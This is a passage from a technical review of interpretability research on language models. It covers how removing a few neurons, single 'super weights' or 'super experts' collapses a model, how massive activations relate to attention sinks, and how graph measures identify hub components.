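An earlier study found even smaller sets. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, rank neurons by how much they react to noise. They run a model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the input vectors 100 times, and compute

Imp(s) = average of |A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy)|

where A_s is the activation of neuron s. They then zero the neurons in order of this score, adding one at a time, and stop when perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold.

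Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to disable each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and 12 of the models needed five or fewer. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. That is far worse than guessing evenly among all tokens, so the model must be assigning nearly all the probability to wrong ones. The effect was much milder in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7 to 101, and zeroing as many as 1,000 didn't produce a hundredfold rise on the passage used to find the neurons.

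For two small models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four neurons they had found:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

As in the "an" community, the set is critical although no single neuron in it is. Leaving any one of the four in place prevents the collapse. The test also shows that every neuron in these two sets contributes to the collapse. In the other 19 models, the set may include neurons that play no part in it, because the search keeps every neuron it removed before the model failed.

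Most of the neurons are in MLP down-projections, near the beginning or end of the network. To check whether the ranking simply favoured that projection, Qin and colleagues applied it separately to other parts of three small models. Zeroing the top 1,000 neurons in the up-projections left perplexity below 500, and zeroing the top 1,000 in the attention heads left it below 110. Zeroing only the three or four neurons from the main search raised it to between about 400,000 and 1.7 million.

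They also scaled the neurons' outputs instead of removing them:

| Multiplier | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

These neurons are less finely tuned than Ji and colleagues' results would suggest. Halving their outputs did little harm, and reversing the sign did far less harm than setting them to zero. If the model depended on detailed information in their activations, reversing the sign should have been disastrous. The size of the outputs seems to matter more. The neurons may supply a very large value that later computations rely on, as happens with attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning. Qin and colleagues mention a possible link to attention sinks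 but did not test it.

### What a score of zero means

A score of zero on MMLU is far below chance. The probability of getting just 100 four-option questions all wrong by guessing is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the score. The model must have either stopped giving answers that the grader could parse or started picking wrong answers systematically, which would require knowledge of the right ones. The sample MMLU prompts in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* ask for the answer in one fixed sentence, and a model that can't write that sentence gets no credit, even if it retains the knowledge needed to answer.

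The results for random removal fit this interpretation. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more neurons, its MMLU score fell past 25% to 21%, 19%, 4% and finally zero.

Qin and colleagues print some of the damaged models' responses. Asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without its seven critical neurons produced a string of backslashes, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated "etto". The three models with about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven of the study's benchmarks, but several measured only whether the output had the right form. The programming score was the share of responses from which code could be extracted, whether or not the code worked. The MGSM score depended on signs of mathematical reasoning, such as an operator or the word "therefore", and not on the final answer.

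Strict grading can also give an intact model a misleadingly low score. With no neurons removed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 19% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the test allowed only 50 tokens per response and this model usually reasons at length before answering.

All seven benchmarks require readable text, as do the four that Ji and colleagues used. Scores of zero on all of them could therefore come from a single failure, the loss of readable text. The sets still meet the definition of a keystone component, since removing them damages many unrelated abilities. But the scores don't show that the neurons take part in arithmetic, programming or recalling facts.

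The failure affects more than formatting, at least in one example. As Qin and colleagues zeroed the three critical neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B one by one, the probability of "Paris" as the next token after the question about France fell from 0.74 to 0.46 and then to 0.000005. After the third neuron was zeroed, 30,697 other tokens were more likely. The knowledge may still be present in earlier layers, but it no longer reaches the output.

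A fairer test of knowledge would compare the probabilities that the damaged model gives to the four option letters and count the highest as its answer. The model would score above 25% if it retained the knowledge but couldn't write answers in the right format, and about 25% if its output had nothing to do with the question.

Qwen3-8B's failure needs a different explanation, because without its keystone neurons the model still predicts ordinary text fairly well but can't complete a task. It scored zero on every benchmark, yet its C4 perplexity rose only 24%, from 15.7 to 19.5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 14,272 random neurons raised perplexity by 61%, and the model still got half the MMLU questions right.

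One possible reason is that perplexity tests each token after a correct passage, whereas a small error in a response the model writes can affect everything that follows. The neurons might also matter mainly for following instructions or finishing an answer, which web text rarely tests. The perplexities are rather noisy, since removing random neurons from Gemma-3-1B-IT appeared to improve its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 299 to 115. Still, Qwen3-8B shows nothing like the million-fold increases in perplexity in other models, and "collapse" seems to cover at least two kinds of failure.

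*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed the neurons most selective for a model's target task. Accuracy fell to zero when about 10% of the neurons had been removed, and the responses were often incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero when about the same share of its neurons was removed at random. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but zero accuracy after removing this many neurons is poor evidence of what those neurons did.

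### Two searches, different neurons

Six models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the sets directly:

| Model | Ji: neurons zeroed | C4 perplexity | Qin: neurons zeroed | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42 | 779 | 4 | 1,410,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 69 | 53 | 3 | 1,080,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 18,824 | 10 | 76,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 20,981 | 3 | 255,000 |
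| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 521 | 23 | 1,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,090 | 7,068 | 3 | 3,700 |

The smaller sets did more harm to perplexity in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the difference is so large that the 69 neurons probably don't include all three that Qin and colleagues found. If they did, removing the other 66 would have to cancel almost all of the damage from removing those three. Removing more neurons can cancel damage, as in the Space Invaders network, but the model more likely has at least two small sets whose removal disables it in different ways.

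The two studies may have searched different units, since a neuron in a down-projection can mean either an input or an output of the matrix. The share that Qin and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B-Instruct implies a total of 226 million neurons, about 180 times the count Ji and colleagues give for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable, but the numbers of neurons removed are still informative.

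Activation was also a poor guide to critical neurons in Qin and colleagues' comparison. In three models of about 70 billion weights, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons with the highest activations raised perplexity only modestly. This shows that high activation alone doesn't reliably identify the smallest or most damaging set. The result doesn't directly contradict Ji and colleagues, because they ranked neurons within each projection and judged damage mainly by benchmark scores, which can reach zero while perplexity barely moves.

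Searching by average activation can also miss critical neurons. A neuron that is barely active on most tokens but essential on a few has a low average, and so does a neuron with small activations that later layers amplify. Neither would reach the fifth step, where Ji and colleagues test for damage. Their method can show that a very active set is critical, but it can't rule out that a less active set is critical too.

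The collapse also doesn't show that the model needs all 90 neurons. Removing just five of them might cause all the damage, while the other 85 are active but unnecessary. The set sizes give some reason to suspect this. Ji and colleagues disabled the base version of Mixtral 8x7B by removing 151 neurons and the version trained to follow instructions by removing 6,400, a difference that would be strange if every neuron in the larger set were essential. They increased the fraction of neurons removed in only a few steps, so a set can easily include more neurons than necessary.

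Testing every subset of a small group would show which of its neurons must be removed together to disable the model. Shilov and colleagues did this for three more of their communities, the largest of which had nine neurons and therefore 512 subsets. A set of 90 neurons has about 10²⁷ subsets, too many to test. But an experimenter could restore the 90 neurons one at a time, leaving each one restored if the model stays disabled and removing it again if the model recovers. This takes about 90 tests and ends with a smaller set that still disables the model. If restoring more neurons never makes a recovered model collapse again, every neuron left in that set is necessary for the collapse.

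### Before and after fine-tuning

Critical sets seem to form mostly during pretraining rather than during instruction tuning. Removing the seven neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also disabled the base models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and removing the three from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also disabled its base model. Ji and colleagues found that base and instruction-tuned models shared many keystone neurons in the Llama and Qwen families, but far fewer in Gemma.

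They then tested whether further training could be limited to the keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.6% on MATH500 before training. After training on 10,000 maths problems, it scored 51.2% when only those neurons' weights could change and 31.4% when all the weights could. Most of that 19.8-point gap is therefore due to full fine-tuning making the model worse. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gained more, rising from 23.6% to 29.8%, compared with 25.0% after full fine-tuning. They did not train the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so the benefit may come from changing very few weights, whichever they are.

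### Models that also read images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical neurons in two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-weight language model. Both have a vision encoder, a module that converts its output for the language model, and the language model itself. The researchers scored each neuron by

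importance = average of |gradient|^α · |activation|

and zeroed neurons from the top of the ranking. They counted the model as collapsed when perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image, was 22 or lower. Intact models scored about 30.

Most of their tests targeted the gate projection, which scales the values inside the MLP block, and the down-projection:

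| Model | Gate projection | Down-projection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 neurons | 4 neurons |
| InstructBLIP | 1,200 to 10,600 | 1,000 to 14,400 |

In LLaVA, the same neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to sofas, and they were in the second and second-to-last layers of the language model. In InstructBLIP, the number of neurons needed to cause it depended on the object, and the smallest set was only about 0.3% of the gate neurons. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect in both models.

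Lu and colleagues found a less sudden decline than Qin and colleagues describe. As they zeroed the first four gate neurons in LLaVA, the CLIP score for pictures of cars fell from 31 to 21, but perplexity stayed stable and jumped only when they zeroed the fifth. Measuring perplexity alone would have made the first four removals look harmless, although the descriptions already contained unintelligible words.

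Damage to the vision parts caused a more limited failure than the collapse caused by removing the language neurons. The models could still write but no longer described the picture properly. In LLaVA, the CLIP score fell below 22 only after the loss of 17% to 30% of the vision encoder, or 61% to 97% of the module that connects it to the language model. Perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. InstructBLIP's connecting module was more fragile. Losing 0.3% to 1.6% of it was enough to lower the CLIP score, but again without a large rise in perplexity.

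Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' neurons differently, so the contrast between five neurons and 1,200 doesn't show that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which ranks neurons by activation alone, and for InstructBLIP they set it to 1, which multiplies activation by the gradient. A neuron the model depends on can have a gradient close to zero, so the InstructBLIP ranking may have placed a small critical set far down the list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not be minimal. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation alone would show whether removing a handful disables it too.

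## Single weights and experts whose removal does the same

A critical component can be much smaller than a neuron. Mistral-7B is a language model with about 7 billion weights, and setting one particular weight to zero disables it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that this lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score. Perplexity diverged to infinity. Some mixture-of-experts models depend almost as heavily on one to ten of their experts. In both cases, the damage seems to come from losing a very large activation that forms in the first few layers and is needed by later attention heads.

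### From one weight to every later layer

The mechanism has four steps:

1. An early MLP block processes the first token of the text, and one of the values entering its down-projection is unusually large.
2. A large weight in the down-projection multiplies that value, and the block adds the product to one entry of the token's residual stream.
3. The residual stream carries the large entry forward almost unchanged until the last few layers.
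4. In the layers between, attention heads at later positions give this token most of their attention.

*House of Cards* (2024) traces the large activations in Llama-3-8B to the values in the first step. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) follows similar activations through LLaMA2-7B, where they appear suddenly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

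An entry this large dominates the rescaling that comes before each block. In Llama models, the rescaling divides every entry by the overall size of the vector:

x̂_i = x_i / √( (1/d) Σ_j x_j² )

where d is the number of entries. Take an invented vector with 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 0.5. After rescaling, the large entry is 64 and the others are only 0.016, so the next block receives almost the same input whatever the token was. Halving the large entry barely changes this: it is still 64 after rescaling, and the others rise to 0.032. Setting it to zero makes all the others 1, and nothing marks the token out any more.

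This may be why halving the outputs of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons did little harm, though it doesn't explain why the model failed when those outputs were still at 30% of normal.

Attention heads depend on the large activation because of how they divide their attention. A head gives each token it can read a score s and turns the scores into weights:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

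A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token has the information it normally retrieves. A token that receives the attention in such cases is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while tokens with a very large activation get slightly positive scores.

Suppose an attention head can read 100 tokens, with a score of 1 for the sink and −5 for each of the others. The sink gets 80% of the attention and each of the others gets 0.2%. If the large activation disappears and the sink's score falls to −5, every token gets 1%. The 99 ordinary tokens then receive 99% of the attention instead of 20%, so the head adds about five times as much irrelevant content to the residual stream. Heads in nearly every later layer would do this at once.

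The heads also lose a nearly constant part of their output. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector at every position, which works like a fixed vector added to the attention output.

### Outlier dimensions, sinks and massive activations

Researchers discovered the later steps of this mechanism before the earlier ones. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described outlier dimensions, entries of the residual stream that have large values at many tokens. Engineers have to preserve these values when they store a model at lower numerical precision. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues reported that language models attend heavily to the first token and introduced the term "attention sink".

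Sun and colleagues then linked sinks to individual activations. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. A massive activation is a single number, in one dimension at one token, whereas an outlier dimension has large values across tokens. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude was above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none contained massive activations.

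LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations per text, in two fixed entries at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that they occur at the first token because every later position can attend to it, and at punctuation because it has little meaning to lose. *House of Cards* found the massive activations of Mistral-7B at the first full stop, but they moved to the first position when the text began with the special start-of-text marker.

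To find out what massive activations do, Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and perplexity is on Wikipedia text:

| Massive activations | Perplexity, LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity, LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
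| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Massive activations are therefore a real case of the almost constant neuron, because the model can't work without them even though they carry almost no information about the input. Sun and colleagues also trained models whose attention had an extra key and value vector to serve as the constant, and these models did not develop massive activations. This suggests that a model needs an attention sink, and that a huge activation in the residual stream is one way to get it.

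### Why a constant did not work for keystone neurons

By contrast, holding keystone neurons at constant values did not keep the model working in Ji and colleagues' test. One possible reason is where the constants applied. Sun and colleagues replaced at most four numbers per text, each at the token where it occurs, with the mean for that position. Ji and colleagues took their constants from the model's responses.

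These constants would erase a massive activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2,000 at the first token and 0.2 at each of the next 999. Its average over the text is 2.2, so fixing the neuron at that value removes 99.9% of the peak. An average over the response alone would be 0.2, because the first token belongs to the prompt. If Ji and colleagues' constants also applied while the model read the prompt, they would have destroyed the sink about as thoroughly as setting the neuron to zero.

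The keystone neurons may also be a different kind of component. They were active throughout the response, which makes them more like outlier dimensions than massive activations. The model may need their exact values, as Ji and colleagues concluded. Sun and colleagues' test doesn't address this, because it did not intervene on any ordinary token. Fixing the keystone neurons to their first-token mean, at that token only, would help separate the two explanations. If the model still worked, the harm in Ji and colleagues' test would have to come from later tokens.

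### Super weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues traced massive activations back to individual weights, which they call super weights. Their search needs only one forward pass. A down-projection with weights W computes

output_r = Σ_c W_rc · input_c

If output channel r and input channel c both spike in the same layer, the likely cause is W_rc, the weight that connects them. To check whether the result depends on the text, Subramanian and colleagues tried 1,000 samples on OLMo-1B. The same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every sample.

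They then zeroed supposed super weights in ten models. For five models they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and for the other five they took the two largest weights in the down-projections:

| Model | Weights zeroed | How chosen | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Yu's positions | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Yu's positions | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
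| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Yu's positions | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Yu's positions | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Yu's positions | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Largest | 8.9 → 8.9 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Largest | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Largest | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Largest | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
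| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Largest | 24.1 → 24.0 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that removing super weights does not harm every language model. Their data can't support that, because the weights were chosen differently in the harmed and unharmed models. The five unharmed models may have super weights that ranking weights by size doesn't find. Qin and colleagues disabled the instruction-tuned versions of two of these models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, by zeroing four neurons in each. Searching the five models for activation spikes would settle the question.

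The results show that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has no effect, even though they are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. A weight contributes its value times its input, so a large weight contributes little if its input is small.

The ARC-Easy scores also help show whether a disabled model has lost its knowledge or only its ability to write an answer. Subramanian and colleagues counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. Four of the five harmed models still fell to between 25% and 34%, which formatting errors can't explain. The fifth, OLMo-7B, scored 60.5% even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold, so it could still tell many right answers from wrong ones.

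### Training only the critical weights

If a model depends so heavily on a few weights, training just those might seem an efficient way to adapt it. Subramanian and colleagues tried this by training parts of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and testing it on others:

| What they trained | Number of trained values | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.6% |
| Supposed super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
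| Supposed super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The same 4,096 with their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank update of the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

A low-rank update (LoRA) trains two thin matrices whose product changes all of a layer's weights together. Training with LoRA and training randomly chosen weights both improved the model, so the failure doesn't come from the choice of layer or from training only a few weights. The random control is a single run, but the gap is nearly 38 points.

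The paper is less clear about what the failing sets contained, describing them in one place as the largest weights and in another as Yu and colleagues' positions. Only two such positions are known for OLMo-1B, so most of the weights in a set of 100 or 4,096 must be something else. The experiment probably shows that a model's largest weights train badly on their own, but true super weights may behave differently.

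A plausible explanation for the failure is that the same change to a weight affects the output 1,000 times as much if the weight's input is 1,000 times larger. Direct training changed the selected weights by 8.2% on average and by up to 31%, while the weights around them stayed fixed. Loss on the training questions fell, but perplexity on new text rose sharply. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which large activations cause large gradients, which cause still larger changes. They did not test this, and they argue elsewhere that their optimiser makes smaller updates to super weights.

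Whichever explanation is right, a component can be critical without being useful to train. Training makes only small changes to a component, and a weight the model can't lose may already be close to its best value. But training critical components can help. Ji and colleagues slightly improved a model's maths score by training only its keystone neurons, which involved whole rows and columns of weights that can adjust together.

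Conversely, the weights that training changes most need not be important. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions in the attention weights that a low-rank update had changed most, then trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without freezing them.

### Super experts

In models with experts, the large activation can come from just a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call these super experts. For each expert e in layer l, they record a(l, e), the largest magnitude that its down-projection outputs on a sample of text. The expert is a super expert if it meets three conditions:

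a(l, e) > 99.5th percentile over all experts

a(l, e) > 1/10 of the largest value in the model

l is a layer where massive activations form

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the four largest values are 744, 540, 430 and 63.5. The threshold in the second condition is 74.4, so three experts meet it. The third condition excludes experts in the final layers that have extreme outputs but don't help create massive activations.

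Su and colleagues removed super experts by skipping them whenever the router chose them. The averages below cover nine standard benchmarks, except that DeepSeek-R1 faced five harder tests of science, maths and programming:

| Model | Super experts | All experts | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 8.7 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.3 → 10.8 |
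| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.8 → 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.3 → 5.2 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, even from the same layers, changed each average by less than 0.2 points. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of the first three models, and the set hardly changed between prose, maths and code samples.

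DeepSeek-R1 failed much as Qwen3-8B did without its keystone neurons. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only 56%, yet it could hardly complete any task. It scored 5% on GPQA Diamond, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost about 15 points on benchmarks that mostly need a short answer, but its score on MATH500, where it had to reason in writing, fell from 88% to 1.4%. In nearly every response on that test, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

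The evidence for the mechanism is better here than for single weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one super expert in each of three successive layers builds up the massive activation, and removing all three eliminates it. Su and colleagues then measured the loss of attention to the first token:

sink decay = 1 − average over heads of (attention to the sink after removal / attention before)

It was about 90% or more across the layers. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, made a much smaller change to the same model: they removed only the channel with the peak from the first super expert's output, and only at the first three positions. The sink still lost two thirds of its attention from the third layer on, while a random change of the same size had much less effect. This ties the sink to the large activation itself, but doesn't show that losing the sink causes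 all of the damage.

### Experts that the router rarely chooses

Skipping an expert leaves a gap in the layer's output, which could cause some of the harm. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, instead let the router send the affected tokens to its next choice. Removing the two super experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, out of 1,664 that the router can choose, still lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by 8.9 points (95% interval 7.8 to 9.9) compared with removing two others from the same layers. Removing just one of the two accounted for 5.2 points, although it raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76.

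Removing half of all the experts lowered accuracy by 6.0 points when Ali and colleagues chose them by how often the router uses them and how much their outputs vary. Choosing by frequency of use alone lowered it by about 12 points. Most of the difference arose because the frequency method removed the super expert whose loss does more damage, which was among the least used half of its layer. Sparing that expert raised accuracy by 5.5 points with one calibration sample and 5.3 with another, closing 91% and 83% of the gap between the two methods.

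Aleksandrov and colleagues found similar failures in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the three super experts receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of the tokens. They tested the model on labeling abusive comments, both unmodified and adapted with learned vectors or a rewritten prompt. They scored it with F1, which measures how well the predicted labels match the correct ones. A model that outputs no labels scores 0.33, because a third of the comments need none.

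When they removed the least used half or three quarters of the experts in every layer, no answers were readable in any case where all three super experts were gone. Two adapted versions failed this way after losing only half their experts, one of them with a single super expert still in place. Aleksandrov and colleagues repeated the removal in both, sparing the super experts and taking out the same number of others:

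| Version | F1, intact | Least used half removed | Same number removed, super experts spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 learned input vectors | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
| 500 learned vectors in every layer | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

A rarely used expert can still be critical, because usage counts only the tokens an expert processes and not the other tokens that depend on the result. A super expert may do its essential work on the first token of each text, but every later position can then attend to that token.

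### Large activations that a model can lose

An extreme output doesn't always make an expert critical. The residual stream in OLMoE is about 100 times smaller in magnitude than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, too small for any expert to meet the super-expert rule's absolute test. A version of the rule that ignores scale flags one expert in OLMoE. When Ali and colleagues removed that expert, accuracy changed by −0.17 points, with an interval from −0.57 to +0.24. They found no super experts in a third model, Moonlight, where activations grow smoothly from layer to layer.

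The model gpt-oss-20b is a stronger test because its two super experts have outputs of about 43,000 and 54,000, compared with less than 1,000 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its router selects them about three times as often as an average expert. Removing both from the original model or one of its adapted versions lowered F1 by at most about 0.06, so neither large outputs nor frequent use made them critical on this task.

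The likely reason is a difference in the attention formula. Each head in gpt-oss-20b has a learned number b that competes with the tokens for attention:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / ( exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k) )

The weights on the tokens can now add up to less than 1, so a head can give every token very little weight without needing a sink token. In the layers where heads can attend to the whole text, removing the super experts lowered attention to the first token from 12.5% to 1.1%. Nearly half of the attention that the first token lost went to the learned number. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested for damage only on comment labelling, so the super experts could still matter for other tasks, such as writing long texts.

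One adapted version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose heads have no such number, also learned to label comments without a sink. It had 500 learned vectors in every layer, trained at a higher learning rate than the version in the table, and no massive activation remained either. Removing its super experts lowered F1 only from 0.807 to 0.803. But the vectors also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia from 7 to 275.

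## How hubs are found

Which components count as hubs depends on how a researcher represents the network as a graph. For example, Varshney, Chen and colleagues mapped the wiring of 279 of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009). Gap junctions, which let current pass directly between cells, join 514 pairs of neurons. Chemical synapses, which carry signals one way, form another 2,194 connections. Varshney and colleagues analysed the gap-junction and synapse graphs separately before combining them, because nobody knows how much a gap junction should count relative to a synapse.

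Within one graph, a node can also rank high by degree, which is its number of links, but not by strength, which is the sum of its links' weights. In the gap-junction graph, a link's weight is the number of junctions between the two neurons. The worm's two RIB neurons have unusually high degrees in this graph, but each has only 19 junctions, which is near the middle of the strength distribution.

An artificial network allows at least three graphs:

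| Graph | Typical node | Link | Threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Neuron | Weight between two neurons | None, or a minimum weight | No forward passes |
| Functional | Neuron | Correlation between two activations | The strongest few percent | One forward pass per text, then a comparison of every pair |
| Causal | Any component | Change in one component after ablating another | A minimum effect | One partial or full forward pass per ablation and input |

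### Links from weights

In a dense layer, every neuron has a weighted link to every neuron in the next layer. If a network has three layers of five neurons, each neuron in the middle layer has five incoming and five outgoing links. All five have a degree of 10, so degree doesn't distinguish them.

A transformer has the same problem on a larger scale, because its components all read from and write to the residual stream. Suppose neuron i adds the vector w_i to the stream, and neuron j in a later layer reads the stream with the weights r_j. Leaving out rescaling and anything the layers in between do, the weight of the direct path from i to j is

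u_ij = r_j · w_i

This dot product sums thousands of terms and is almost never exactly zero. Practically every neuron is therefore linked to every neuron in every later layer, and its degree depends only on its layer.

Weighted measures can distinguish the neurons. If W_ij is the weight from node i to node j, the incoming and outgoing strengths of node i are

s_in(i) = Σ_j W_ji

s_out(i) = Σ_j W_ij

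*Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) adds a neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths together, while *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (2024) keeps them separate. Both calculate strength by summing the weights with their signs, so a neuron with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 has an outgoing strength of zero, as if it had no outgoing links. Summing absolute values avoids this.

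Even with absolute values, a neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths can change without affecting the network's output. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted input plus a constant, multiplying the incoming weights and the constant by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the neuron's incoming strength becomes ten times as large and its outgoing strength a tenth as large, so a ranking by either one can change. The product of the two strengths stays the same, so it is a safer measure for this kind of neuron.

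Strength also leaves out the signals that pass through the weights. This is one reason the size of a neuron's weights predicted damage poorly in the digit networks described earlier. Strength may be more useful for comparing whole networks. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, found that accurate and undertrained networks had clearly different distributions of node strength, but that difference doesn't show which neurons an accurate network needs.

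### Links from correlated activity

A functional graph links neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, build one for a single layer at a time, with the entries of the residual stream as nodes. They run the model on 256 to 1,024 tokens of text and record the value h_i(t) of each entry i at each token t. The link between entries i and j is their Pearson correlation:

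r_ij = Σ_t (h_i(t) − m_i)(h_j(t) − m_j) / √( Σ_t (h_i(t) − m_i)² · Σ_t (h_j(t) − m_j)² )

where m_i is the average of h_i over the text. The correlation is 1 if the two entries follow each other exactly, −1 if they move in exactly opposite ways, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Every pair has a correlation, so this graph is also complete until the researcher applies a threshold. A layer of Pythia-160M has 768 entries and about 0.6 million correlations, counting each pair in both directions. A layer of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 entries and over 26 million correlations. Zheng and colleagues tested how many of the links matter by training a simple model to predict a text's perplexity from its graph. In three small language models, the predictions had an R² of about 0.9 with all the links and above 0.6 with only the strongest 1%. The strongest links therefore give a good deal of information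 about how well the language model predicts a text, but they don't show which neurons it uses to do so.

A correlation doesn't show which of two entries affects the other, and two entries can be correlated just because an earlier component writes to both. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so an entry with tiny values can have as many strong links as one with huge values.

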